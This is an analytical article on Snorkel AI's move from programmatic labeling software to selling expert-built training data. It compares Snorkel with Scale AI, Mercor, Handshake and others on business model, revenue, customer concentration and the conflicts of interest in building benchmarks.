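Suppose a bank needs to know which contracts it must amend before LIBOR ends. One labeling function, a keyword rule, votes "amend" if the contract mentions LIBOR. Another, a date rule, votes "leave" if the contract expires before LIBOR ends. The votes conflict for a loan that mentions LIBOR but expires before it ends. If the keyword rule is right 80% of the time and the date rule 90%, and both labels are equally common, the label model gives "amend" a probability of 31%. The bank's lawyers can write these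 rules in an afternoon and apply them to a million contracts.

Ratner gives a 30-page legal research report with 50 citations as an example of output that is hard to check. Such a report has no single label to vote on, because good reports can differ and a report with the right conclusion can still rely on a case that a higher court has overturned. Counting how many graders call it "correct" would hide their reasons.

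A rubric partly solves this problem by breaking the evaluation into smaller questions, such as whether the report cites the leading case or covers all three states. Many of these have yes-or-no answers, so voting becomes possible again. Suppose a rubric has 20 such questions, and an AI grader answers each correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. If three such graders vote, and their errors are also independent of each other's, the majority has a 97.2% chance of being right on each question and a 57% chance of being right on all 20.

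Shared errors are still a weakness, as they were for labeling functions. Three language models may all accept the overturned case because they were trained on similar texts, more of which contain the older ruling. Voting also can't determine whether 30 pages of individually correct points add up to good advice. A lawyer therefore still has to set the standard, though programmatic methods can help apply it.

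### What changed between the two businesses

| | Programmatic labeling | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| What Snorkel sells | Software with which customers label their own data | Finished tasks, environments and rubrics |
| Who buys | Mainly large companies, such as banks and insurers | Frontier labs, large cloud companies, other businesses and the US government |
| Who supplies the knowledge | The customer's own experts | Outside specialists recruited by Snorkel |
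| What software does | Applies the experts' rules to each example and weighs the votes | Helps to generate tasks and environments, finds where models fail and does part of the review |

The strongest evidence for a reversal is that Snorkel now has to supply the experts, whereas its customers used to. A bank that used Snorkel Flow already employed people who understood its contracts, so Snorkel could add customers without finding more lawyers. Now it has to recruit specialists for each field it enters and find them new work as models learn to do their earlier tasks. In its early marketing, Snorkel criticized rival products for depending on large numbers of outside workers.

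Ratner replied in April by insisting that Snorkel is "not a staffing firm". It charges for data instead of hours, so every hour of expert time it saves on a dataset adds to its profit. That gives it more reason to keep automating than a vendor that bills by the hour. But Snorkel also saves money when it skips a necessary check, and a customer may not notice until a model has trained on the faulty task.

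## How Snorkel compares with Scale AI and other data vendors

Snorkel differs from its rivals more in what customers get for their money, and in who bears the loss when the data turns out to be useless, than in its use of experts. Its rivals also hire lawyers, doctors and programmers.

### Four things a data vendor can sell

A lab that wants its model to get better at reviewing contracts could buy labeling labor, sending a vendor 10,000 contracts with instructions for marking them. It could buy access to experts, with the vendor finding and screening lawyers and the lab's researchers directing their work. It could order a finished dataset and let the vendor decide how to make it. Or it could buy a reinforcement learning environment, such as a simulated law office with a document store and a search tool. Several vendors sell more than one of these.

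| Company | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Labeling labor, expert work and finished datasets, plus AI applications for companies and governments |
| Surge AI | Labeling labor and datasets from its own network of contractors |
| Mercor | Access to vetted experts |
| Handshake | Access to vetted experts, many of them from its job site for college graduates |
| micro1 | Access to vetted experts |
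| Labelbox | Labeling software, along with people to do the labeling |
| Snorkel | Finished datasets and environments, plus custom agents |

Scale began with labor, and Contrary Research describes a workforce of 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela who label data for customers such as Toyota and General Motors. Mercor charges labs an hourly finder's fee for connecting them with scientists, doctors and lawyers. Data Phoenix reported that when Mercor raised money in October 2025, it was paying more than 30,000 contractors an average of $85 an hour, for a total of about $1.5 million a day. That pays for roughly 17,600 hours a day, or 35 minutes per contractor. The size of an expert network, including Snorkel's, is therefore a poor guide to how much work its members do.

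The categories were already blurring by June 2025, when AIM Research noted that Labelbox and Scale were both marketing their platforms as end-to-end.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

That same month, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The shares carry no voting rights, but Wang is now Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.

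Other labs had good reason to worry about this, because a lab that orders training data has to show the vendor what its model does badly. Labs also give vendors test sets, product roadmaps and prompts for unreleased models, according to *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Google, which Sacra calls Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, and OpenAI wound down its work with Scale soon afterward. Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. That equals 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million.

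In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo quoted in San Francisco Chronicle's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025), interim chief executive Jason Droege wrote that "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly", and he merged 16 teams into five. He did not blame lost customers, but OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* adds that he also cited "shifts in market demand", which could include Google's departure. Overhiring and the loss of Google could both have contributed, since overhiring becomes a bigger problem when a large customer leaves.

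Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said in November 2025 that the data business had grown every month since the deal, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025). But a business can grow every month after a large loss and still be smaller than it was before. For example, if sales fell from $60 million a month to $40 million and then grew 3% a month, they would reach only $46 million after five months.

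Scale told Forbes that its total revenue rose to just under $1 billion in 2025 (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). That total includes revenue from its applications business and from Meta, so it doesn't show how much other labs still buy.

By late 2026 Scale was still a large data vendor, but its managers expected most of its future growth to come from applications. In July it named Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive and said applications would overtake data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Scale AI (2026) said in its announcement that its data supports "many of the major frontier labs".

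In early December, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves those labs. A spokesperson said the company was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, which seems to conflict with the reports that both had left. They may have returned for some work, or Faisal's list may be out of date.

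### The move from generalists to specialists

Some of the best evidence that labs want experts comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, which doesn't sell data. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 workers from the team that labeled data for its chatbot, Grok. It was cutting back on generalist tutors and planned to increase its specialist tutors tenfold, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025).

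This supports Ratner's view that general labeling has lost value. However, the tenfold increase was only a plan, and if the specialist team was small, it could still add fewer people than xAI had laid off. The tutors also worked directly for xAI, so labs may want many more specialists without needing a vendor like Snorkel to supply them.

Scale was changing its workforce too. TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing an interview with Droege that month, reports that about 15% of Scale's contributors had doctorates and around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. Droege called the new work "skill capture", in which experts show how experienced professionals reason. Scale had hundreds of thousands of contributors, and 15% of even 200,000 would be 30,000 with doctorates. That is comparable to Snorkel's entire network of tens of thousands, though a doctorate is only a rough sign of useful expertise.

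### Comparing revenue

Vendors' revenue figures cover different periods and different kinds of business.

| Company | Latest figure | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion | All of 2025 | Data and applications |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Everything customers paid, including experts' wages |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Annualized run rate, 2026 | AI training only, including experts' wages |
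| Snorkel | $375 million | Annualized run rate, September 2026 | The whole company, before production costs |

The Mercor figure comes from financial documents seen by The Information, a technology news site. It was 70% more than Mercor took in during all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. The Information also reported Handshake's figure, which was up from $550 million in January 2026.

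Much of this money goes to the experts. SiliconANGLE (2025) explains that Mercor counts everything customers pay as revenue but keeps only a percentage fee. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* includes the defense that audit firms recommend this practice and that Surge and Scale follow it too. The accounting is legitimate, but it makes a company that passes on most of its income look as large as one that keeps it.

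Mercor's own numbers from October 2025 allow a rough estimate of what it keeps. If it paid experts $1.5 million on each of 260 working days, it would pay them $390 million a year. Its run rate was then approaching $500 million, so it would have kept about 22%. The same share of the $614 million would be about $135 million.

Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* estimates that Handshake had annualized gross revenue of $1.1 billion in April 2026, and about $450 million after paying contractors. That suggests Handshake keeps 41% of its revenue, but the total appears to include its older job site, which has few contractor payments. Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* put the job site's revenue at $200 million in August 2025. If that had not changed by April 2026, AI training would account for $900 million of the gross revenue, and Handshake would keep $250 million of that, or 28%.

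These net figures are not comparable with Snorkel's $375 million, because Snorkel also has to pay its experts out of that money. Comparing gross figures is fairest, and by that measure Mercor and Handshake are each roughly three times Snorkel's size. Snorkel may keep more of each dollar than they do if automation saves as much expert time as Ratner says, but it has not published a margin.

### Ratner's claims about his rivals

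The claim that Snorkel is "not a staffing firm" depends on who pays for failed work. Suppose lawyers write 100 tasks, spending 10 hours on each at $85 an hour, for a total of $85,000. A vendor that adds a fee of $25 an hour bills the lab $110,000, even if the lab's model already passes most of the tasks. A vendor that charges $1,200 for each task the lab accepts receives $120,000 if the lab accepts all 100. If the lab accepts only 60, the vendor receives $72,000, which is $13,000 less than the lawyers' pay, before any other costs.

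Snorkel's business is closer to the second kind, since Ratner says customers sometimes pay only for tasks that expose a model's weaknesses. His claim therefore distinguishes Snorkel fairly well from Mercor, but less well from Scale, which has long sold labeled data as well as labor. The difference may also matter little to the experts, since Snorkel AI's *Scale AI competitors and alternatives* offers them "paid, remote, project-based opportunities".

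Ratner also claimed on Chain of Thought that Snorkel is replacing "legacy players" that sell simple labels from huge crowds. That description fits Scale's early business much better than its current one. Droege insists that Scale is more than an annotation company, and he wrote to staff that reliable AI "depends on human intelligence", according to Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026). Ratner says much the same about Snorkel's data.

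Snorkel has probably won some work that would once have gone to Scale. But Sacra says Handshake and Surge benefited when customers left Scale, and SiliconANGLE suggests that Mercor did too. Scale's revenue also grew in 2025, while the whole market was expanding. These figures are consistent with several newer vendors growing faster than Scale, and Snorkel is one of the smaller ones.

He most harshly criticized companies that sell only environments, such as a copy of a customer database. He said many of them "don't really understand how AI works", because a vendor has to design tasks and environments together.

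But a lab could buy an empty database and have its own researchers add the records and tasks. That would be sensible, especially if the lab wanted to keep its tasks secret from vendors. Ratner himself conceded that the full package matters whether or not a single vendor produces it, which weakens his criticism considerably. He also named no companies, so it is hard to check whether any company holds the view he attacked.

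### Whose data is better?

No independent public study appears to have compared the quality of these vendors' data. A researcher could compare it fairly by giving each vendor the same budget and instructions, training a copy of the same model on each vendor's data, and scoring the copies on tasks that none of the vendors wrote. Labs can run such tests privately, but they have little reason to publish the results. Repeat orders are weak evidence of quality, because a lab may also choose a vendor for speed, price or secrecy.

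Snorkel's comparison page compares two coding benchmarks. Scale's SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories. It checks whether a code change makes failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel built with Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has 100 tasks from 12 repositories. It also scores whether the new code is bloated and whether it follows the project's conventions.

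The first benchmark is therefore broader, while the second examines each solution more closely. Snorkel rightly warns against comparing scores across the two. A well-designed benchmark shows that a company can write good tests, but doesn't show that models learn more from the training data it sells.

### Few customers and easy exits

In the first half of 2026, Mercor got about 91% of its revenue, roughly $559 million, from makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Snorkel has not published how much of its revenue comes from labs.

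Google's retreat from Scale showed how quickly such revenue can disappear. Sacra calls data labeling a commodity service with low switching costs, and labs can use several vendors at once. Leaving may be even easier once a vendor has delivered a finished dataset, because the lab keeps the data and has no further obligation to the vendor. Snorkel's best protection is probably its researchers' knowledge of where a customer's model fails, which a new vendor would have to learn from scratch.

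A vendor's confidential data can also leak without a change of owner. In March 2026, an attack through third-party software reportedly exposed up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Scale has separately sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee took more than 100 confidential documents, some about customer strategies. Labs that worry about such leaks have another reason to do the work themselves, and Faisal reports that the biggest labs are bringing more of it in-house.

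### Selling the lessons and writing the exam

Snorkel sells training data to labs, builds tests that rank their models, and pays other researchers to build more tests. In October 2026 it expanded its Open Benchmarks Grants tenfold, to $30 million. Snorkel says the money funds new benchmarks, efforts to find weaknesses in existing ones, and a fellowship for researchers.

Private test tasks could influence the training data a vendor sells. Senior SWE-Bench keeps 50 of its 100 tasks private. If a vendor sold a lab close copies of ten private tasks, the lab's model could gain up to 20 percentage points on the private half without getting better at engineering. There is no evidence that Snorkel has done this. The university partners offer some outside scrutiny, but Snorkel's chief scientist, Fred Sala, is also a professor at Wisconsin–Madison, and Princeton's Karthik Narasimhan is on Snorkel's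 list of advisers and affiliates.

The choice of what to measure is a subtler problem. Ratner said the grants especially favor benchmarks with complex environments, long sequences of steps or complex outputs, though the program is open to other ideas. Snorkel sells data for these same kinds of difficulty. A benchmark that exposes a real weakness is useful to everyone, but it also creates demand for Snorkel's products. Scale has the same conflict of interest with SWE-Bench Pro, and so does Mercor with the benchmark of business tasks it released in January 2026.

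Ratner defends public benchmarks against the complaint that developers tune their models to the tests. He compares this to studying for an exam instead of learning the subject, and argues that such misuse of a benchmark "does not diminish its value as a tool". He also says public benchmarks need private and specialized tests alongside them. That is a good answer to the complaint about overfitting, but it doesn't address a test-maker's financial interest in the results. Snorkel could reduce that conflict of interest by letting an outside body hold the private tasks and by disclosing which of the labs it ranks are its customers.
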